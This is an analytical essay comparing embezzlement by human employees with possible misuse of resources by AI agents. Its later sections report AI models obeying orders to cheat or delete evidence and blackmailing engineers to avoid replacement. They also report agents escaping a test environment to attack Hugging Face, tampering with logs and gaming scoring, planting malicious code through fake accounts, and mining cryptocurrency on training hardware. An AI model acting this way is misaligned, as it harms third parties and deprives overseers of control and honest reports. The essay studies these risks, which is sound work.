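Tax investigators noticed that she reported far too little income for the way she lived. She had bought more than 80 vehicles and 1,500 pieces of jewellery. Living beyond one's means is the most common warning sign in the ACFE's cases, and here it led investigators to her, but only after more than six years. If she had saved the money or quietly given it away, they would not have had this clue.

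Jamie Petrone had much less formal authority. As director of finance and administration for Yale's department of emergency medicine, she could approve purchases below $10,000, the same limit as the purchasing manager in the earlier examples. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in *Yale Med School Employee Charged with Stealing and Selling Millions of Dollars* that she ordered computer hardware the department did not need, kept each order under the limit and had it shipped to an outside company that paid her for it. The scheme had begun by 2013 and continued well into 2021, according to Michigan Public (2022), which reported her guilty plea.

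Prosecutors put Yale's loss at $40,504,200, New Haven Biz reported. If every order was below $10,000, she needed at least 4,051 of them, or about nine a week for more than eight years. She took roughly $390,000 a month, almost as much as the imaginary factory's entire monthly budget.

As with the purchasing manager, a limit on each order did not cap the total. A $50,000 monthly ceiling on everything she could approve alone would have limited the loss over the same period to about $5 million, unless she had found a way around that too. It would also have sent many legitimate purchases to someone else for approval.

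### Unauthorised trading at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, caused a far larger loss, apparently without stealing anything. His desk was supposed to keep its net position, the difference between its bets on rising and on falling prices, within a risk limit of €125 million. The bank's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), found that by January 2008 he had bet €49 billion on rising share indices, 392 times the limit. He had entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so the net position looked small.

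Kerviel began in 2005 with small sums. In January 2007 his manager resigned, and the bank did not replace him until April. By the end of March, Kerviel's hidden position had reached €5.5 billion.

At the end of 2007, his unauthorised trades were €1.5 billion in profit, so the bank would have made money if it had found the scheme then. He went on to build up the €49 billion position in less than three weeks, and the bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, for a net loss of €4.9 billion. The average loss per month is almost no guide to the danger the bank was in. The size of the position is a much better one, because each 1 per cent fall in the indices would have cost about €490 million.

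The inquiry found no sign of embezzlement, but Kerviel's hidden trades raised the profits he reported and therefore the bonus he could expect. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000. Whether this was diversion is debatable, since he pursued profit, which the bank wanted, by means it had forbidden. Either way, the bank lost more than 16,000 times his 2007 bonus, which shows that an agent's potential gain can be a very poor guide to the principal's potential loss.

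The case also complicates the definition of exposure. Kerviel was authorized to trade only a small fraction of what he traded. The bank's actual exposure depended on which trades its systems would accept from him, and a trader willing to enter false data could get past the limit.

The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* reports that the bank failed to follow up 75 warnings, while *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* puts the number at 93. Neither number shows how alarming the warnings should have seemed at the time, because there is no count of the alerts that honest traders set off. Still, some warnings were hard to overlook. In November 2007, a futures exchange wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading, and in one question it mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. Managers had also raised his reluctance to take holidays with him four times, and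 accepted his explanation.

It is less clear whether anyone helped him. In February 2008, the bank's investigators had found no sign of collusion. By May, they suspected an assistant who had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. The assistant belonged to a separate division and was supposed to provide the first check on Kerviel's activity. If he colluded, he was the corruptible supervisor in Tirole's model. But the investigators could not question him about this because of the criminal case, and they left it to the courts to confirm their suspicion.

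Mediapart reported that Kerviel insisted his superiors knew what he was doing, and that they denied it. The bank's inquiry supported the superiors, but the bank had an interest in that conclusion. According to Mediapart, an appeal court in Versailles later found that the bank's faulty controls had allowed the offences, delayed their detection and played an essential part in the size of the loss. The court relied heavily on the bank's inquiry, which makes its criticism of the bank more credible, since the bank had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

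### What the extreme cases establish

| | Crundwell | Mello | Petrone | Kerviel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Controlled the city's bank accounts | Determined whether grant money was available | Approved purchases under $10,000 | Traded within a desk limit of €125 million |
| Missing or defeated check | Nobody else reviewed all the bank statements | Nobody established that the recipient provided no services | The limit applied to single orders, not to the total | The limit applied to net positions, which false trades reduced |
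| Total loss | $53.7 million | $108.9 million | $40.5 million | €4.9 billion |
| Duration | Almost 21 years | More than 6 years | More than 8 years | About 3 years |
| Loss relative to money controlled | Budget not given; about $3,400 per resident | Budget not given | Budget not given | 10% of his largest position |
| How it came to light | A stand-in requested every statement | Tax investigators compared her income with her spending | Not explained when prosecutors announced the charges | Finance staff checked capital requirements |

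In the three cases where we know how the diversion was discovered, someone outside the usual line of supervision noticed it. This fits the ACFE's finding that most tips come from people whose job is not to look for fraud.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. The Crundwell case proves that a small town can fail to notice the loss of several million dollars a year. It can't be used to estimate how many comptrollers steal, because press releases don't cover those who never stole or were never caught.

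For the same reason, the table cannot show how dangerous each missing check is. Many organisations probably have approval limits that are as easy to get around as Yale's, but no employee who would want to get around them.

A principal deciding what to spend on prevention needs to know how often frauds of different sizes occur. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that 1 comptroller in 10,000 does what Crundwell did and 2 in 100 commit a fraud of the ACFE's median size, $104,000. The expected loss per post is then about $5,400 from cases like Crundwell's and $2,080 from ordinary fraud, so the rare cases are the larger problem. If only 1 in 100,000 does what she did, the expected loss from such cases drops to about $540, and ordinary fraud is the larger problem. Case histories can't reveal the real frequencies, however many are collected.

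### Court-appointed guardians

Some people have authority over another person's money without being that person's employee. When an adult can no longer manage his affairs, a US court can appoint a guardian to manage them for him. The guardian's principal, known as the ward, usually cannot check the guardian's work, so the court is responsible for supervising the guardian.

GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each. The sums are much smaller than Mello's, but they could be nearly everything the victim had. In Alaska, a mentally ill veteran's inheritance fell from $90,000 to almost nothing in three years, partly because the agency acting as his guardian bought services at hugely inflated prices.

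An estate can lose money through a guardian's neglect as well as through diversion. A retired New York judge's estate, worth several million dollars, dwindled to almost nothing in six years under court-appointed guardians, and much of that loss may have been due to neglect. The misappropriation that GAO could trace in court records came to at least $327,000. The estate had also run up $1 million in taxes, interest and penalties, and one guardian spent $120,000 of the judge's money renovating a property the judge no longer owned.

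Courts failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases. In North Carolina, a guardian took $332,730 from one victim over 14 years, or about $2,000 a month. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which paid him the victim's benefits, suspended him when he failed to file accounts two years in a row. It reinstated him once he had filed them, but never told the local court, which could have removed him as guardian, about the missed filings.

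GAO also tested how hard it is to become a guardian. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and both met the certification requirements in all four states where they applied. GAO had chosen states that did not require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so stricter states might have rejected the applicants.

The 2010 report selected its 20 cases partly for their large losses, and it warns against generalizing the results to all guardians. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) found no reliable national figures for the number of guardians, older adults under guardianship or cases of abuse by guardians, so it was still unclear how common such abuse was.

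### Financial advisers who kept working

Much better records exist for US financial advisers, who must register and disclose complaints and disciplinary actions. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, assembled the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. In an average year, 0.6 per cent of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure, and 7.28 per cent had at least one in their career.

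Egan and colleagues defined misconduct more broadly than diversion. They counted six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory actions and customer complaints that ended in a settlement. A quarter of the customer and regulatory disputes involved unsuitable investments, and about 7 per cent involved alleged fraud. An adviser might recommend an unsuitable investment for the commission or out of ignorance. The median settlement was $40,000. The figures cover only misconduct that somebody noticed and pursued.

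Bad luck or unreasonable customers cannot explain most of the recorded misconduct. Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27 per cent had two or more disclosures, compared with about 2 per cent if misconduct were random. The abstract of the published version, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), gives the share of repeat offenders as roughly a third.

Most of these advisers kept working in the industry. In the year after misconduct, 52 per cent stayed at the same firm, 21 per cent joined another and 27 per cent left the industry. Since 9 per cent of all advisers leave in any year, misconduct seems to have driven out fewer than one in five. Egan and colleagues also found that firms that hired more advisers with misconduct records were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct.

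This weakens the deterrent in Becker and Stigler's condition. If an agent who is caught loses her wage premium only with probability q, the premium that keeps her honest is:

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/(pq)

Setting q to 27 per cent, the share of advisers who left the industry, raises the $100,000 premium in the earlier example to about $370,000. That estimate is somewhat too high, because advisers who changed firms after misconduct tended to move to lower-paying firms and so also lost part of the premium.

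## AI agents with delegated authority: tests and incidents

Suppose the factory replaces its purchasing manager with an AI agent that answers to the owner and can approve invoices of up to $10,000. If the owner tells it to backdate invoices to save tax and it obeys, it commits misconduct on his instruction. If he tells it only to cut costs and it invents a rival quote to pressure a supplier into a discount, it commits misconduct for his benefit but without his instruction. The agent commits diversion only in a third case, when it spends the factory's money on computing time for a purpose the owner never authorised.

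Researchers have mostly tested whether AI agents will lie or break rules for a goal that someone else set them. These tests are weak evidence about theft, because an agent that lies for its owner might never steal from that owner.

It also matters who gives the instruction. If the finance director tells the agent to pay a shell company he owns, the agent is following orders, but his employer has not authorised the payment. The director is diverting the money with the agent's help.

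### How often AI agents obey requests to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, adapted the die-roll experiment to delegation. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for every point in the reported results. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so cheating could raise a participant's pay from 35 cents to at most 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reports to a machine:

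| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The machines were simple programs that followed their settings, so the differences come from the people using them. People seem to cheat more readily when they don't have to state the lie explicitly. But the result for the dial depends on a strict standard. Köbis and colleagues counted everyone who set the seven-position dial to anything short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest.

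The dial also makes it harder to distinguish misconduct that a principal orders from misconduct that he merely benefits from. A participant who chose "maximize profit" had not told the machine to lie, but it could earn more only by lying. Köbis and colleagues give commercial examples, such as a ride-sharing algorithm with a profit target that urged drivers to relocate so that a shortage would raise fares. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* suggests that nobody explicitly told such systems to cheat.

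To compare human and machine agents, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by doing what the instructions asked. The machine agent was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which players reported their earnings and 35 per cent of the reported sum went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute gives these rates of obedience to requests for full cheating:

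| Game | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time.

The die-roll game showed no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Of the 390 participants, 55 said they had asked the machine to cheat fully. If GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent of those requests, it would produce about 51 fully dishonest sets of reports, while human agents obeying 42 per cent would produce about 23. Replacing people with machines can therefore more than double this kind of cheating even if requests for it don't increase.

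An employee who refuses to cheat may also report the scheme. Tips from employees exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in the ACFE's survey. If a dishonest director gives his orders to an obedient AI agent instead, there is one fewer person who might report him.

Three other models behaved much like GPT-4 in the die-roll game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o obeyed 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting the rolls. GPT-4 usually became honest after any of them, but the other three usually went on cheating unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's instructions. A company could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to foresee each form of cheating and forbid it by name.

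The gap between humans and machines may be smaller at work, where refusing a manager who decides on promotions is harder than refusing a stranger who offers a few cents. The models tested are also old, and their successors have had more safety training. But a principal who wants dishonest agents may seek them out. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

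### An order to destroy evidence

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested whether a model would obey a much worse instruction. The model monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with orders to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. An employee writes that he has found evidence of fraud and will report it to federal investigators. He goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and later writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the model that he has taken care of the employee permanently, and asks it to delete the employee's messages. Because the chief executive owns the firm, deleting the messages would be misconduct on the principal's instruction.

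Rivasseau ran this story ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026. The models deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs, or 66 per cent. In 85 of those runs, they first wrote that they were hiding evidence of fraud or violence.

Individual models differed sharply from this average. Twelve deleted messages in at least half of their runs, and seven of those did so in every run. The other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2) never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man in all ten runs. A company's risk therefore depends heavily on which model it uses.

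Ten runs are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that deletes evidence 26 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of deleting none in ten runs. All the runs also used the same story, and small changes to it could change what a model did. In earlier trials, GPT-4.1 refused to delete the messages if the chief executive spoke openly of murder, although it deleted them in all ten runs of the final version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deleted them when the signs of injury were fainter.

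Few office systems will ever receive a cry for help from a bleeding whistleblower, and Rivasseau expects real cases to be much less dramatic. Agents would not necessarily behave better in those cases. The trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a model may comply more readily when the wrongdoing is less obvious, as it usually is in ordinary fraud.

The models may also have recognised the test. When Rivasseau asked whether they were in an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 said yes every time and GPT-5.2 seven times in ten. The question itself was a clue, so he could not tell whether they had behaved well in the main test because they recognised it as a test. He also thinks developers had probably trained the four well-behaved models on similar examples.

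### Acting against the company

Rivasseau based his method on a 2025 study in which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether a model would turn against its own principal. A model with access to a fictional company's emails discovered that the company planned to replace the model or change its own strategy. In many runs, the model acted against the company, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

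If a model did this in a real company, it would be protecting itself with access it was given for its work, which fits the definition of diversion. The classification is less clear when a model resists a change of strategy, because it may be defending a goal the company gave it earlier. Rauba and colleagues conclude from the test that either a conflict of goals or a threat to the model could be enough to provoke misconduct.

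The results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs (the rate for Claude Opus 4), but that no Claude model has done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. It describes the original problem as affecting models across the industry.

The new safety training probably explains much of the drop from 96 per cent to zero. But Anthropic used this test as a case study while improving that training, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test would be. Similarly, a clean background check is weak evidence of how an employee will behave in a different job.

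None of these tests gives an agent real money to manage for months. Shops run by AI models come closer, and Anthropic has set some up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. A researcher can use a shop's accounts to estimate the agent's slack, by comparing the shop's profit with what a competent shopkeeper would have made. She would have to check individual payments to find diversion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

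In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

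*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct. About 1,200 agents, each in its own environment, communicated through a message board that nobody had approved. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

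It is debatable whether this was diversion. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem." If so, they broke the rules for a goal that OpenAI had set, much as Kerviel broke his bank's rules for profits that the bank wanted. But OpenAI ran the evaluation to learn what its models could do, and it could not learn that from a faked score. Similarly, a salesman who invents orders to meet his target does not give his company the sales it wanted.

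OpenAI later described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The computing time they spent deceiving the scoring system therefore served a purpose that OpenAI had not authorised. This makes the case closer to diversion than the phrase "solving the evaluation problem" suggests, although there is no sign that the agents took money or used that time for anything beyond raising their scores.

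Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

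OpenAI took nine days to grasp what was happening if the count starts at the attack, but longer if it starts when the underlying behaviour first appeared. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that this behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

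Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and considered events from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of what happened in May comes only from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the last week of that period.

OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible and, if true, makes the incident a poor guide to the agents that customers use. But OpenAI reached that conclusion after the incident, when it knew what the safeguards needed to catch.

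### Attacks on people outside the test

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, identified an incident in its own evaluations in July. The most serious behaviour came from Mythos 5, one of the models involved in Anthropic's breaches. It tried to insert malicious code into a software project belonging to people with no connection to the test, and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described these people as "personas" in the exercise.

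Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They went back to the point just before the attack and made as many as 16 changes to the summary of earlier work that the model was using as its memory. Each change suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not harm anyone.

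After about four changes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 changes, it attacked in every observed run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would do harm. An employer who asked such an agent about the rules would learn that it knew them, but not whether it would follow them during a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may work better for direct questions than for long tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training.

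Mythos 5 also produced bad arguments for continuing. For example, it took a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All of the arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, because honest confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

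Employees who steal also justify it to themselves, but they rarely leave a written record of their reasons that an auditor could read. An AI model often does write out its reasoning, which a company can monitor with a second AI system. This check is weaker when the model gives bad arguments for its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own incident, because the stated reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

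This is better evidence about whether agents respect limits than about whether they take things for their own ends. Mythos 5 was pursuing the task that AISI had set, and the victims were strangers, so none of this was diversion in the ordinary sense.

### What simulated attacks can show

AISI has since measured how often models attack outsiders in simulations. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, up from 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against dangerous requests were off during the test.

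*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) accepts that Astra may have attacked more often partly because it realised that its targets were imaginary. The paper argues that the attacks were still a failure to follow instructions, because they clearly violated the scope of the task.

Suspicion can also make a model look better than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues found no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in their re-creation of the incident. They think this may be partly because the model's reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its conduct. A model may attack more if it suspects that the people involved are not real, but less if it suspects that its behaviour is being graded. Tests can therefore overstate or understate the rate of attacks, and a more realistic simulation would not necessarily give a lower rate.

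The real incidents weaken the objection that such behaviour appears only in artificial settings. Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people, so a model can be wrong when it believes it is in a simulation. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is artificial.

But the incidents all happened in security evaluations, where the models' task was to break into something, often with safeguards reduced. A purchasing agent has less reason to attack anybody, but it has an opportunity to misuse money, which none of these evaluations offered.

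### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The clearest report of diversion comes from a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team was training an AI agent called ROME by letting it attempt tasks with software tools and rewarding success. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that ROME used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency (perform calculations that earn new coins) and opened a connection from one of the team's machines to an outside computer.

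The team had not asked for mining, and the agent's tasks did not require it. The paper describes the agent as "quietly diverting compute away from training" and raising costs. If the account is right, this looks like diversion.

The researchers discovered this when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their servers, not by watching the agent's training. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. They then compared the alert times with the agent's logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had been running code.

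That comparison is good evidence that the agent's actions led to the traffic, but it does not explain the motive. The paper calls the behaviour a side effect of the training method. Coins would not have helped the agent with its tasks, so it is unclear why training would have encouraged it to mine them. It is also hard to tell whether the mining was deliberate, as the definition of diversion requires. A stated plan in the logs, or evidence that the agent chose where to send the coins, would suggest that it was, but the paper's account covers neither.

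That account also gives no dates, amounts or durations, so readers cannot work out a loss rate or a detection lag from it. The loss could have been significant. In a hypothetical example, eight processors that rent for $2 an hour each would cost $11,520 over a 30-day month of constant use, more than the $9,400 a month that the ACFE gives for human fraud.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider public in March. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions, and nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed the mining. The researchers had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but an independent review of the logs could still find a more ordinary explanation, such as that the agent installed software for another purpose and the software then began mining.

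Axios also mentions an agent, created by AI engineer Dan Botero, that decided to look for a job without anyone asking it to. The agent presumably used some of his computing resources, but if he was happy to let it continue, this was closer to a tolerated perk than to diversion.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Companies often learn of an incident well before they announce it, so the date of disclosure is a poor substitute for the date of discovery:

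| Incident | Start | Responsible organisation knew | Disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 (underlying behaviour from May) | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | — |
| AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | July | Later, in a public report | AISI |
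| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | No date given | No date given | December 2025, in a research paper | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |

Anthropic disclosed its breaches about four months after the first one occurred, so that breach went unnoticed for at most that long, and possibly for much less time.

These lags are far shorter than the 12 months of a typical human fraud, but they could hardly have been longer. Mythos 5 and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack were new in 2026, and an incident that began in April could not have lasted a year by July. The human record has the same truncation problem, but less severely. Breaking into another company also tends to attract attention because the victim has its own security staff, who would not be alerted if an agent quietly overpaid a supplier.

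In two of the four incidents, security systems or staff outside the team running the agent raised the first alert. This happened even though OpenAI's researchers had the agents' messages and ROME's developers had its logs.

### Why the incidents give no rate

These cases cannot show how often AI agents misbehave, because the number of comparable deployments is unknown. Four incidents would be a rate of 1 in 2,500 if organisations had run 10,000 deployments, but 1 in 2.5 million if they had run 10 million. It is also unclear which deployments are comparable, since an agent that answers customers' emails has a different task and different access from one that looks for security flaws.

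The number of incidents is also uncertain, because these four are only the ones that somebody noticed and an organisation then chose, or felt obliged, to disclose.

Even in the Hugging Face case, where we know both how many agents attacked and how many there were, we can't estimate how likely an individual agent is to attack. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58 per cent) joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages. If one agent's proposal persuaded the rest, the 700 decisions are closer to one independent decision. Without a shared message board, the same agents might have launched no attack, or several unrelated ones.

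## From human figures to AI agents: what carries over and what does not

Propensity, loss rate, detection lag and exposure apply to an AI agent as they do to the purchasing manager. But the figures for them come from people, who draw wages, spend what they steal and work beside colleagues who talk. An AI agent with the same authority differs on each of these points, and some of these differences raise losses while others lower them.

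### No wage or prison to lose

An AI agent earns no wage premium and cannot go to prison, so in Becker and Stigler's condition nothing offsets the temptation. An agent that wanted the money would take it whenever it had any chance of getting away with it. This points to a higher propensity to divert money than human employees have.

But the condition assumes that the agent wants the money. An agent that does not want it can be honest without a wage to lose. Developers can also train a model's inclinations directly, which no employer can do with a manager. If the training works, an AI agent's propensity to divert money could be lower than any person's, and the principal would not have to pay an agency rent for honesty.

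A principal could try a substitute for the wage, such as a promise to keep an honest agent running. This might backfire, because a threat of replacement deters only an agent that expects honesty to save it. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the threat of replacement led older models to act against the company.

### No personal consumption

People often steal because they are short of money or resent their employer. According to the ACFE, 45 per cent of perpetrators had a problem at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing their job. An AI agent has no debts and no career to be disappointed in, so it should be less inclined to steal.

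An AI agent may have other reasons to take things. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers reward models in training for solving problems by whatever means the models can find, and suggests that this could give them a motive to grab extra computing power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. The report counts using resources the agent was not meant to have as overstepping. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

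On this evidence, an AI agent that diverts resources will probably look more like an employee who takes money from another department's budget to meet a deadline than like Rita Crundwell, who stole city money to buy horses. If so, how likely an agent is to divert resources would depend mostly on how hard its task is.

An agent also needs somewhere to hold or use what it takes. It would need an identity or a human accomplice to open a bank account, which lowers the risk of cash theft. A cryptocurrency wallet removes much of that obstacle. Stealing computing time avoids it entirely because the agent can use the time immediately, as ROME apparently did when it mined cryptocurrency.

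METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed what agents could do with computing power inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considered "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report*, the agents also could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. These findings suggest that exposure depended heavily on whether anyone was looking. However, any company could have quietly withdrawn before publication, so METR might have lost the evidence least flattering to the companies.

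### Speed

AI agents can cause losses far faster than people. Jamie Petrone took $40.5 million from Yale through at least 4,051 orders placed over more than eight years. A program placing one order a second could place 4,051 orders in 68 minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues report that early on the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to make the company's servers release unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on them.

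Fast theft should also attract attention sooner. If the time to detection falls by the same factor as the rate of theft rises, the loss stays the same. But many checks happen on fixed dates. If the finance director reads the accounts at the end of each month, an agent that empties the budget on the second has four weeks before he notices, however conspicuous the theft.

A monthly cap on total spending limits losses no matter how fast the agent spends, so speed increases potential losses most where the principal caps each payment but not the total.

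A patient agent could also choose to steal slowly. METR found that agents in early 2026 were much better at engineering than at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. They would probably have been poor embezzlers, although this may soon change.

### Many copies with one disposition

Copies of one AI model have had the same training, so if one would divert money in a given situation, the others probably would too. This is less true of two purchasing managers, who have different consciences and different debts. Shared dispositions need not change the average propensity to divert money, but they change the pattern of losses. Instead of a few thefts every year, a company may have none for years and then many at once.

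*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising a version of this worry, in which many institutions use the same model and its errors become perfectly correlated across them. Agents' errors are unlikely to be perfectly correlated, because agents process different invoices and the output of language models is usually partly random.

Buying models from several developers may help a company less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on one dataset. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across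 Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a system is.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement between models depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are included. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two strangers will often both choose it. These studies also measure mistakes rather than theft, and models that make the same mistakes might not commit the same thefts.

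The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about conduct. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. Imitation may explain this just as well as a shared disposition. The agents were not unanimous, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

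The attackers were also a small share of the agents launched. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only about 1,200 took part in the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones given an impossible task by mistake. The copies seem to have shared a readiness to cheat under particular conditions, so the number that misbehaved depended on how many faced them.

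Thefts by different people can also be correlated. Roughly half of the ACFE's cases involved two or more perpetrators, and most Ugandan schools received none of their grant, so officials in many places must have been taking money at the same time. Even strangers can behave alike when they face the same temptation and weak checks. Thefts by AI copies may be much more correlated than thefts by people, but the difference is one of degree.

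### Easy coordination

Human accomplices have to find one another, agree on shares and trust each other to keep quiet. In the earlier example of collusion, the purchasing manager would have paid the finance director up to $150,000 for his silence. An AI supervisor with the same goal as the agent it supervises needs no bribe. Coordination among AI agents could therefore raise the loss rate, and lengthen the lag if the supervisor joins in.

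It can also raise exposure. Ten agents that may each approve $10,000 can together pay a false $100,000 bill in ten parts without any of them exceeding its limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a general feature of attacks on agent systems, in which individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm.

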